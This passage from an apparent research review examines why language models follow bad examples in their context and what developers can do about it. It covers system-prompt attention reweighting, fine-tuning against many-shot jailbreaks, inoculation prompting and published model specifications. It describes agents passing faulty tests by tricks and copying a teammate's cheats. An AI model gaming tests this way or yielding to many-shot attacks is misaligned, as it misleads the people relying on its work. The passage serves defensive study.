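Suppose the system prompt's share has fallen to 4% and k is 0.5. The new share is the square root of 0.04, which is 0.2, or 20%. Every token in the system prompt gets five times its former weight, and the weights of all other tokens shrink by a sixth so the total remains 1. A smaller k makes the intervention stronger, and k = 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

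Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B, in 16-turn conversations. One repeated the system prompt, hidden from the user, before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and amplified the difference between its predictions. All three methods lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, especially at higher strengths, so the team compared them at equal losses of accuracy. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the others. It worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked best later. Classifier-free guidance helped greatly in the first round but much less afterwards.

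The loss of accuracy is easy to understand, since attention given to the system prompt is taken from other text, including the user's latest question. More attention to an instruction should strengthen it regardless of what had weakened it, so the method's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The team used five system prompts and one model that is now obsolete, so a developer today would have better reason to try repeating the prompt, which needs no access to the model's internal workings.

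### Changing the training

Developers can also train a model to resist bad examples. Anil and colleagues found that this only postponed the harmful answers, but Ackerman and Panickssery later had more success. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included long runs of bad answers followed by a good one, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. The fine-tuned model almost never gave a bad reply, even after 48 bad examples. For three of the four collections, the probability of a bad reply no longer rose with the number of examples.

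The two results may differ because the training contexts differed in length. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts with up to ten bad answers, and Ackerman and Panickssery on contexts with 8 to 65. But Ackerman and Panickssery tested with no more examples than they had used in training, so their result can't establish what happens at 500. For the collection where the probability still rose, they estimated that an attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, about four times what the model's context could hold.

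Their work also bears on the fear that a model trained to resist bad examples will lose its ability to learn from good ones. The fine-tuned Llama kept its performance on a task it could learn only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. The task was simple, labelling ones and zeros as odd or even, and the training had included similar puzzles to protect this ability. Still, the mechanisms behind following bad examples and learning from good ones can't be so closely linked that training must damage both.

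In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model will not adopt it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained on code that passed its tests by tricks, and changed the training prompts to request code that worked only on those tests. In four settings, models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the ability that the training was meant to teach. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment in two model families, although the models still wrote insecure code. This fits the character account, on which a requested trick is not a sign of malice. However, *Conditional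 misalignment* reports that an inoculated GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes inoculating only part of the training data, to narrow the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back and to preserve the traits that developers want.

### What developers ask of their models

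Published behaviour specifications describe how training aims to make a model treat examples, tool output and earlier turns. Under OpenAI's chain of command, tool output, quoted text and the assistant's earlier turns have no authority. The first version of the Model Spec already required models to treat any instructions inside quotations, attached files and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

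These rules are consistent with the advice to mark material as evidence. Liu and colleagues' system message told Gemini to treat one block of text the way OpenAI wants its own models to treat all such text. A model that fully met the specification would not need the message. Under the rule about later instructions, a user who wrote "follow the style above" early in a conversation can cancel that instruction by saying so.

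The ranking is less helpful when the context shows examples of conduct but gives no instruction. If a developer's message includes three sample answers without an explicit instruction to follow them, the developer still plainly wants the model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain of command also covers details that instructions leave open, and agents should fill these in while controlling the side effects of their actions.

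Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It names a few things that Claude should never do, but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. Claude is meant to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself, and to act well in cases that a rule would not have anticipated. This covers the gap left by a ranking of instructions, because a model with good judgement would recognise that eight earlier tricks do not justify a ninth. The weakness is that a record of bad conduct seems to affect judgement itself. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, some agents judged that a teammate's confession had made cheating normal practice.

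### Opposite advice

The views disagree most directly about whether to delete a violation or keep it and condemn it. If agents copy what they see, any visible violation is a danger, even one marked "rejected". If they respond to disapproval, that label teaches them what the project won't accept, and deleting the violation removes the lesson. The evidence favours deletion when the developer mainly wants to prevent the same violation from being repeated. Most of Vaid's agents copied even a rejected cheat, and very few cheated when they saw only honest work. But the rejected cheat also showed agents how to pass a faulty test. An agent with a sound test has less use for that method and might benefit more from seeing it rejected.

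A long record of good work raises a similar problem. An advocate of displayed norms would keep eight honest solutions in the context because each demonstrates the desired conduct. On the attention account, a shorter history would be safer because the user messages and tool results around those solutions dilute the system prompt. A reasonable compromise is to keep two or three good solutions near the end of the context, where models tend to give examples more weight, and put the rule after them.

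The tricks may have to stay because later work depends on them. In that case, on the character account, attributing them to another agent would help, since they would no longer be evidence about this one. If the agent follows norms, this could make matters slightly worse, because other people's conduct defines a descriptive norm. The evidence on whose conduct has more influence is mixed, so a developer would have to test the particular model. Either way, the attribution should be true, because a false one would defeat the purpose of preserving who said what.

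Anchoring a model's character conflicts with wanting it to adapt. OpenAI wants its models to follow relevant social norms and to pick up what people want from context, which requires them to match the manner of the conversation to some extent. Activation capping limits this adaptation whether the user wants the model to play a pirate or a criminal.

Requesting the trick during training keeps it from becoming part of the model's character, but permitting it in a conversation encourages the model to use it. For example, a purchasing director's authorisation stopped some of Okamoto and colleagues' assistants from following the regulation at all. A developer who inoculates a model must therefore remove the permission from the prompts used in deployment. The coding agent's system prompt should forbid hard-coding even if its training prompts asked for it.
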